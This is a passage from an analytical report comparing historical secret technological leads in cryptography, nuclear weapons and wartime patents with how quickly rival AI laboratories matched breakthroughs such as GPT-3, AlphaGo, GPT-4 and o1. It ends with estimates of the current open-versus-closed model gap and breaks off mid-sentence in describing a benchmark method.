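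The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this work. They suggested public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published their key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the cipher now called RSA, which computes *M*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *N* for a chosen *e*. Cocks's cipher is the special case in which *e* equals *N*. Diffie and Hellman's key exchange was the same as Williamson's, except that it required a prime modulus. These were the same discoveries, unlike some entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list.

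GCHQ was ahead of public researchers by about six years and five months on the general idea, and three years and four months on the cipher. It kept its work secret until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's proof and about 21 years after the idea had become public (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). The agency seems to have gained little from the wait. *So who invented public key encryption?* (Asecuritysite, 2019) quotes Ellis as telling Diffie, "you people made much more of it than we did."

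The dates also count against LeCun's claim that others need only know that something is possible. GCHQ knew from January 1970 that such a cipher could exist, but took three years and ten months to find one. After Diffie and Hellman's talk, outsiders made the same step in ten months. The most likely reason for the difference is that many more people could join the search once the idea was public, which means a larger *n* in the waiting-time model.

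### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known since 1974 of a powerful attack that researchers elsewhere later named differential cryptanalysis.

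DES passes a message through 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the secret key *k* and feeds the result through small lookup tables called S-boxes. The attacker encrypts two messages, *m* and *m*′, and follows the difference between them. If ⊕ marks every position where two strings of bits differ, then

$$(m\oplus k)\oplus(m'\oplus k)=m\oplus m'$$

so the unknown key cancels out. The S-boxes then give the attacker something to work with, because they don't treat all differences equally. In one of them, a certain difference between inputs produces the same difference between outputs for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2. By chaining likely differences through the rounds and comparing the prediction with the encrypted output, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

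IBM chose its S-boxes so that no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs. A chain that involves *n* S-boxes therefore succeeds with a probability of at most about (1/4)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the wiring between rounds made every chain involve many of them. An attack on the full cipher needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, which is far too many to be practical.

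The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had advised IBM on the cipher. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage in code-breaking. Some of the ideas surfaced in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. IBM was therefore 14 to 16 years ahead, and it took 20 years for outsiders to learn that it had known about the attack.

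Anyone could study the cipher throughout that time. Researchers worked out several of its design rules by reverse engineering and had evidence of a secret, but many wrongly suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trapdoor for the government.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. According to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The American test stayed secret from the public for only three weeks, until the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later, the American government released the Smyth Report, which described how to separate uranium and produce plutonium but left out implosion, the technique that sets off a plutonium bomb.

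Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on a summary of Britain's research. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later supplied detailed plans of the implosion bomb. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the lead might have been five or six. *Are you really in a race?* gives espionage more weight and says the Soviets could not have caught up in four years without it. Both claims are guesses about what would have happened without spying. The Americans had expected the Soviets to need a decade.

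Sometimes a spy's report helped most by showing that something could be done. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed evenly with the material that slows its neutrons. They calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they didn't have. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. They then considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps. This is LeCun's mechanism, except that the hint came from a spy instead of a product.

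American secrecy itself gave hints about the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when prominent physicists and chemists began to vanish from the journals, and doesn't mention Flerov. In either case, the missing papers were a clue only because physicists had published so freely before. The clue may not have changed much, since Soviet spies had already reported the British work by the time Flerov wrote. A deletion from the Smyth Report later revealed a secret in a similar way. The first printing mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the government removed the sentence from the next one. Soviet readers compared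 the two versions line by line and saw which sentence the Americans had wanted to hide.

Publishing a discovery didn't guarantee that rivals would learn of it. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940. The Germans needed that measurement but apparently never noticed it, and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

A country that knew how to make an atomic bomb still had to pay for the factories. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the money went on building and running huge plants. British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

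### Leads in other technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed the years in which different countries acquired strategically important technologies. Ord reproduces the rows for the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The table includes them alongside the cases above.

| Advance | First group | Next group | Lead time | Secrecy period |
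|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | almost 28 years |
| RSA-type cipher | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Researchers outside IBM, 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | 20 years |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 3 weeks |
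| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | about 1 year | not listed |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | about 1 year | not listed |

In these cases, how long a discovery stayed secret had little to do with how long its discoverers stayed ahead. The world learned of the bomb within weeks, but other countries took years to copy it. GCHQ kept its secret long after losing its advantage.

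Bostrom's dates depend on what one counts. The Soviet device of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. If one counts the first true Soviet fusion bomb, tested in 1955, the American lead grows to three years. For missiles, what one counts even changes which country led. *Are you really in a race?* dates the first successful Soviet ICBM test to August 1957 and the first American one to November 1958, which puts the Soviet Union 15 months ahead.

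The leads were also short only over the nearest rival. China acquired the fission bomb 19 years after the United States, and France acquired an ICBM 26 years after. Britain's date for the ICBM, 1968, is when it bought American Polaris missiles, so it didn't have to catch up by itself.

### American patents under secrecy orders

American patent records are a better guide to how secrecy usually turns out than a handful of famous cases, because they offer a much larger sample and historians tend to pick dramatic cases. In July 1940 Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep an application secret, and let it withhold the patent for as long as national defence required. Officials from any of four agencies could trigger an order. The applicant could not appeal, and later faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders,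 on roughly one in 25 applications. In fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of filings at the height of the war. Almost all the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date as a natural experiment. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 was free after a few months. He identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979, and excluded those from the Manhattan Project because they stayed secret after the war. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Instead he compared the gap between secret and open patents for early and late filings:

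$$(S_{1945}-O_{1945})-(S_{1940}-O_{1940})$$

*S* is the chance that a later patent cites a secret patent filed that year, and *O* is the same chance for open patents in the same technical field.

Long secrecy reduced later invention. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer. There was no such difference among contractors, perhaps because they could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years without ending whole lines of research.

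Firms that received many secrecy orders became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those with no government customer. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

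The secrecy orders apparently kept information from the public. Gross took words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents and tracked them in other patents and in millions of digitised books. Their use jumped in 1945, once the government began lifting the orders. If rivals had been reinventing all these things within months, the words should have spread earlier. But an independent inventor who applied for a patent on the same thing would probably have received a secrecy order too, which may partly explain why the words didn't spread sooner. The study also measures only what became public, so it could miss the same invention made in a foreign laboratory.

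### What made the secrets last

Secrets lasted longest where few people were looking for the same discovery. In cryptography, most experts worked for governments, and most outsiders thought public-key encryption was impossible. In AI, by contrast, several rich companies are trying to build the same kind of system and know how much it would be worth. Clancy finds that duplication is most common under these conditions. By one estimate, others would have rediscovered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within about six months. That implies a combined rate of two discoveries a year, about 80 times the rate Clancy found for ordinary research.

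State control also helped. GCHQ could forbid its mathematicians to publish for decades, and American inventors risked prison for breaking secrecy. AI companies rely on employment contracts, and their staff can leave for a competitor. Gross notes that the patent office still has its secrecy powers under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, but these apply only once someone files a patent application, and a laboratory that wants to keep a discovery secret has little reason to file one. Ord estimates from the Soviet case that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, and he expects secrecy to be harder in peacetime or in a commercial setting.

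GCHQ also had no product on sale, so nothing prompted outsiders to start looking. AI laboratories are in the same position only with their unreleased models, which earn nothing from customers. IBM's DES cipher is a closer comparison for models already on the market, because customers could use and test it while its designers concealed what they knew. IBM kept its method secret for at least 14 years, but the NSA encouraged the secrecy and few outsiders studied ciphers at the time.

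## How long did other groups take to match past AI breakthroughs?

As far as anyone knows, no AI laboratory has kept a breakthrough to itself for as long as GCHQ or IBM did. In the best-documented cases, the first rival caught up between two days and 14 months after the breakthrough became public. Many of the actual leads were longer, because the leading laboratory often had its system for several months before announcing it.

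### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Given a few examples of a task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, GPT-3 could do it without further training. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces how other groups responded. Cottier studied nine models with help from about 30 experts.

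Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every word) trained to predict text using at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations. GPT-3 took about three times as many. Seven of the nine models met the definition. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, since a developer can use a lot of it and still train a weak model, so he also compared test results where he could.

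DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3, with its Gopher model, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Outsiders couldn't get the weights of a matching model until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and researchers had to apply for them. Meta had set out to replicate GPT-3, and Cottier counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualified, with an average about 2% below GPT-3's on 14 tests. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely much worse than GPT-3 overall, so 23 months is probably an underestimate.

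Both OpenAI and DeepMind held back their papers. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published. He allows three months for testing and writing and treats the other four as delay. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher a year after training the model, and he counts nine months of that as delay. Counting from the end of training for both models, OpenAI's lead lasted about 14 months. For most of 2021, the public did not know that DeepMind had built a better model than GPT-3.

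Would secrecy have made the lead longer? To find out how surprising GPT-3 was, Cottier combined three estimates of when a model of its size would otherwise have appeared. The average trend in training compute pointed to 25 months after May 2020. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models pointed to two months, and a remark by a researcher who had trained such models suggested twelve. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

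$$0.3\times25+0.5\times2+0.2\times12\approx 11\text{ months}$$

GPT-3 therefore came nearly a year ahead of expectations. But other groups were also training larger models, and a DeepMind researcher told Cottier that colleagues there had begun to scale up before GPT-3 came out. Cottier judged that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken anyone else another six months to either build a model as capable or discover the scaling laws behind it. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, weights and compute.

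Cottier's 90% interval for that estimate runs from one month to 18 months. OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by keeping quiet if the low end is right, but at the high end it could have trained a successor before anyone matched GPT-3. Cottier's best guess for how much the news of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google is also six months. If so, without that news Gopher would have arrived 13 months after GPT-3 was published instead of seven.

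### What held other groups back

OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's architecture and training settings, so most of the method was public. Other groups mainly lacked compute. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run of OPT-175B, roughly a seventh as much, and $6 million in all. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Newer chips accounted for much of the saving, and other companies had since released software for training large models.

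Expertise was the next biggest obstacle, even though compute cost about 16 times as much as labour on average. A group needed people who had already trained models with billions of weights, and there weren't many of them. Money could partly make up for inexperience by paying for more failed attempts. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a total compute budget of $2 million, but that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it with $10 million.

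EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to match GPT-3 with fewer resources. A cloud company lent it chips for free, but its final model had 20 billion weights, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and performed significantly worse. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed the group by about two months, and the lack of a ready-made dataset by about four weeks. OpenAI's published settings saved it roughly a month. These are short periods compared with the 23 months it took for an open model to match GPT-3.

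Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. After GPT-3 made this clear, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that knowing something is possible can be enough, at least for a rival that already has everything else. Groups with fewer resources also needed several million dollars to act on that knowledge.

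Meta's timetable also partly supports LeCun. The OPT project took 78 days from start to trained model, 33 of them for training, and Meta published its paper about four months later. This fits well with LeCun's second premise, that rivals catch up fast once they try. But more than 16 of the 23 months passed before Meta started the project.

Image generators seem to have spread faster because they were cheaper to train. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. By August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a rival of broadly similar ability. Cottier estimated that its developers needed about a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3, on chips that were about six times as efficient, which would have made training about 36 times cheaper.

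### AlphaGo and LeCun's three months

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result secret until it published a detailed paper in *Nature* in January 2016. That March, the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that others had reproduced AlphaGo within three months "even without particularly detailed information", but the record doesn't support this for the original program.

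Facebook (now Meta) already had a Go program, but it played like a strong amateur. A Japanese program, Deep Zen Go, lost a match to the veteran professional Cho Chikun that November. The first convincing rival was probably Tencent's Fine Art, which won a computer tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, 14 months after the *Nature* paper, and beat a leading young professional later that month. By then an improved AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

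LeCun may have been thinking of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, which DeepMind described in October 2017. Tian and Zitnick (2018) recount in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that their team at Facebook began to reproduce it in early 2018 and released a working program on 2 May. The work took at most four months, which is close to LeCun's figure, but the release came six and a half months after DeepMind's description. The team also had plenty of information, because DeepMind had published the method and a second paper had followed in December, though DeepMind kept its code and trained model private.

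The Facebook program won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports a final record of 20 wins and no losses against top professionals. The program also won 198 of 200 games against Leela Zero, the strongest program the public could download, which volunteers had trained by pooling their computers. Facebook AI Research says it trained its program for 15 days on 2,000 graphics processors, which few other groups could have afforded. As with GPT-3, a rich company could catch up in months, while volunteers with the same papers were still behind.

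LeCun's other example took longer. He told Manyika he was struck by how quickly others adopted deep learning, which he said took 18 months from the first papers on speech recognition. The speech researchers had published their results and wanted people to use them.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out chains whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and compare the predictions with those shapes. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest, which ran from May to August. On 30 November, the organisers announced that it had beaten every other group by a wide margin.

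DeepMind outlined the system in a talk at the conference that week but released neither a paper nor code. Minkyung Baek, David Baker and their colleagues at the University of Washington set out to build something similar from what they had heard. Their program, RoseTTAFold, processed the chain itself, the distances between its parts, and their positions in space at the same time, passing information back and forth among the three. The team posted a preprint in June 2021, six and a half months after the talk. A month later, the two groups published their papers on the same day, and DeepMind released its code.

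RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not reach it. An academic consortium matched AlphaFold 2 in mid-2022 with OpenFold, which it trained from scratch using DeepMind's published method. Working from DeepMind's talk, the RoseTTAFold team, one of the most experienced in the field, got most of the way in half a year, but a full match came about 19 months after the talk and 11 months after the paper.

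### GPT-4

In his study, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less in future. OpenAI soon did so with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 with a report that included test results but not the model's size, architecture, training data or training compute.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, which gave it a seven-month lead before rivals could study the product. Some outsiders used the model during that time without knowing it. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only five weeks later, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. Until then, users could see that Bing's new assistant was unusually capable, but Microsoft hadn't said which model it used.

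Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release, which is still the longest lead on record. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it around the beginning of March 2024, about 19 months after GPT-4 finished training.

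GPT-4 is a good test of LeCun's argument because rivals had strong reasons to try to match it. They knew the model existed, they could query it, and ChatGPT's popularity had already shown that many people wanted such a product. Matching it still took them a year. They may have been slowed because OpenAI withheld its method, but a shortage of chips may also have delayed them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3.

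GPT-4 stayed on top for a year, and no later model has lasted as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* counts 17 changes at the top since Claude 3 Opus took over, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company's lead over its rivals can last longer than these stays, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one.

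### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

News of OpenAI's work on reasoning models got out about ten months before the company released one. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and aimed to improve reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview two months later, on 12 September.

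Leaks revealed the project's existence almost ten months before o1's release. The reports gave little detail about the method, and outsiders don't know whether they changed any rival's plans. But they suggested a direction, and anyone who followed it would have found the published methods that preceded o1.

DeepSeek showed a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and claimed similar results in mathematics. It released the full DeepSeek-R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. A day later, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that also scores slightly above o1-preview in Epoch AI's data.

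By then OpenAI had released the finished o1, which came out in December 2024 and scores 142.7 on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1, at 139.7, had matched o1-preview (135.9) but not o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March 2025 with a score of 144.9, ending a lead of just over three months, the longest since GPT-4's.

OpenAI has not published when it finished training o1-preview, so it is unclear how long it had really been ahead. R1 came 14 months after the first report of Q*, but that report described a system that solves school problems, which is not the same as o1-preview, so its date can't serve as the start of the lead.

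### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, within days of each other, gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the competition's coordinators graded Google's. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the human time limit, and both failed on the sixth problem.

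Neither company can have copied the other in two days, so they must have reached the result independently. This was hardly an accident, because everyone in the field knew the next target and the date the new problems would appear. Google DeepMind had reached a silver-medal score the year before, with programs that needed people to translate the problems into formal code and took up to three days to solve some of them.

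The contest's fixed date also limits what the case can show about lead time, because either company could have had a system that strong weeks or months earlier without the results revealing it. Others were not far behind. Within days, two researchers in Los Angeles reported getting five correct solutions from Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it repeatedly check and correct its own work. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached a gold-medal score on the same problems.

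### The cases side by side

The table counts from the month outsiders learned of each breakthrough, and also from when the system first existed if that date can be estimated.

| Breakthrough | What rivals had to go on | First comparable result | Months from disclosure | Months from completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | detailed paper | Fine Art, March 2017 | 14 | 17 |
| AlphaGo Zero | detailed papers, no code | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6½ | about 13 |
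| GPT-3 | detailed paper | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | about 14 |
| GPT-3, with weights that outsiders could obtain | detailed paper, access to the product | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | about 31 |
| AlphaFold 2 | conference talk | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 (slightly less accurate) | 6½ | at least 10 |
| DALL-E 2 | paper, demonstrations | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ | unknown |
| GPT-4 | product, test results | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 | 19 |
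| o1-preview | product, outline of the method | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | unknown |
| o1 | product, outline of the method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | just over 3 | unknown |
| Olympiad gold | none needed | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 2 days | unknown |

We date AlphaGo's completion to its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo Zero's to April 2017, when DeepMind submitted its paper, and AlphaFold 2's to the end of the contest. Each system may have existed earlier.

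In every case with a known completion date, the leader stayed ahead for at least ten months, counting from completion. The work was secret for three to seven of those months, so counting from the announcement misses a large part of the lead.

The last column can also overstate the gap. Except for Gopher, it counts from when the leader finished its system to when the rival released or announced one, but rivals also test their models before release. If Anthropic spent four months testing Claude 3 Opus, for instance, the true gap between GPT-4 and its first equal would have been 15 months, not 19. Meta finished training OPT-175B about four months before publishing it, which shortens that gap from 31 months to about 27.

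Rivals did not reliably match a breakthrough faster when its developer disclosed more. They took 14 months to match AlphaGo, even with a full paper, but only four to match o1-preview, when they had just the product and a few hints. The later cases were mostly quicker, perhaps because by 2024 several companies had large stocks of chips and teams that had trained similar models. In 2016, a group that wanted to match AlphaGo first had to build up much of this.

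### What counts as a match

How long other groups took to match GPT-4 depends heavily on what counts as a match. Google claimed in December 2023 that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it had tried, which would make GPT-4's lead nine months. Measured by the ECI, the lead was about a year. It took about 16 months for a matching model that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, to be released in July 2024.

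Even on a single scale, the date when another group caught up can be uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with a margin of error from 121.4 to 133.4, and Claude 3 Opus a score of 126.9, with a margin from 124.5 to 131.9. The ranges overlap so much that Claude 3 Opus may have been slightly worse than GPT-4, in which case GPT-4's lead ended after Claude 3 Opus was released.

A combined score can also hide the ability that made a model a breakthrough. In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering. It scores 134.3 on the ECI, only 1.5 points below o1-preview. By that measure, OpenAI's lead had almost disappeared within six weeks. But o1-preview's advance was in hard mathematics and programming, where long reasoning helps most, and a rival needed its own reasoning model to match it there.

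In Go, AlphaGo Zero and the Facebook program never played each other. The Facebook program won all its games against professionals, which shows that it was stronger than they were, but so was every version of AlphaGo from 2017. The Facebook program's record therefore doesn't show whether AlphaGo Zero would have beaten it.

A rival that matches a model may still be behind the laboratory that made it. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months later. A follower could match every model in the table within a year and still always be behind the leader.

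### Why famous cases may mislead

The table includes only breakthroughs that somebody matched, which pulls the average lead down. Suppose laboratories made ten breakthroughs three years ago, and rivals matched six of them after six months but still haven't matched the other four. The average lead would be six months counting only the matched cases, but at least 18 months counting all ten.

Publicity probably shortens leads as well. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew a huge audience, and Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that most sped up the spread of models like GPT-3. Interest in GPT-3 surged some time after the paper came out, when people with early access began posting what it could do. A better way to clean data or keep a large training run stable attracts no such attention, so rivals may take much longer to match it, or may find another route without knowing the first existed.

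Other errors make leads seem longer than they usually are. GPT-4 is in the table partly because its lead was unusually long. Some of the other leads may have ended before anyone announced it, because a company that has matched a rival's model may still be testing its own. The clearest example is Gopher, which DeepMind said nothing about for a year.

The sample is also narrow. OpenAI or DeepMind made every breakthrough on the list, and both companies wanted to publicize their work. The table necessarily leaves out any breakthrough that its owner never announced. The GPT-3 figures come from a single study, whose author warns that some of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

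## How far ahead are the leading laboratories now?

Independent testers now give hundreds of language models the same tests, so they can track the gap between leaders and followers month by month. Most of them compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and test. According to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), the open-weight models that come close to the frontier are now all Chinese. The best known are DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM series. The gap between open and closed models is therefore roughly the gap between China and the United States. Recent estimates of this gap range from two to ten months.

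### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers take the follower's score on the day of its release and look up when a leader first scored as high. If the follower scores *S* on date *D*, and *T*(*S*) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, then

$$\text{gap}=D-T(S)$$

In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb applied this to scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and scored 51. The first closed model at that level, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had come out 3.4 months earlier.

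By then GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also released in June, scored 60. The 3.4-month figure shows that Z.ai had reached the level of early March, but not how long it would need to reach 60, which nobody can measure until an open model gets there.

When the leader speeds up, the measured gap can understate how long a follower will need to catch up. Suppose a leader gains ten points a year and a follower repeats its path six months later, five points behind. The leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't. Half a year later, the follower reaches the score the leader had when it sped up, so the measured gap is still six months. But the leader is now ten points ahead, and the follower will need a year to gain those points.

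Much of the political argument is about that second number. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead China. That limit depends on how long China would take to reach today's American level, but nearly all published estimates measure how long it took to reach earlier American levels.

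### Epoch AI's four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a great deal over that period. It disappeared in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and returned when OpenAI released o1-mini.

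Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average gap of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. The extra month is weak evidence that the lead is growing, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had also changed its method, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

The 8 points are harder to square with the four months. Epoch AI has put recent progress at the frontier at about 15 points a year, and at that speed 8 points take

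$$\frac{8}{15}\times 12\approx 6.4\text{ months}$$

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. Every score is uncertain, so its researchers draw many random samples from the test results and recalculate the index for each one. They count an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so an open model that scores lower in 90% of them still counts as level. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months, which is close to the gap implied by the points.

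The lenient rule avoids counting a lead that may be noise, but it resolves every doubtful case in the follower's favor. Six months is a better estimate of the most likely gap from the same data.

### Two models and many gaps

The choice of test matters even more than the treatment of ties. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (released in April 2026) are good examples because several groups tested both.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding tests, and Opus 4.7 was only two months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models' hacking skills with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with simulated attacks on whole computer networks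 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

| Tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice of tests | 2 months or less | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | just under 7 months | at least 7 months |
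| Government tests of overall ability (CAISI) | 6 months | 8 months |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, a more modest claim than the company's choice of tests would suggest.

For both models, the gap is smallest on tests the developers picked and larger on long tasks and tests with private questions. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

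The likely cause is that developers train towards public tests. Some may fail to remove test questions from their training data, and many train on similar problems, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Closed laboratories can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models probably do it more aggressively, so it warns that its four-month estimate may be too short. Lambert, who builds open models, says the leading American laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter, and that public tests are easier to overfit.

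Some of the private-test gap, however, may come from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running the models on servers it controlled. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup, and still found gaps of six and eight months.

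### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) borrowed its method for DeepSeek V4 Pro from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

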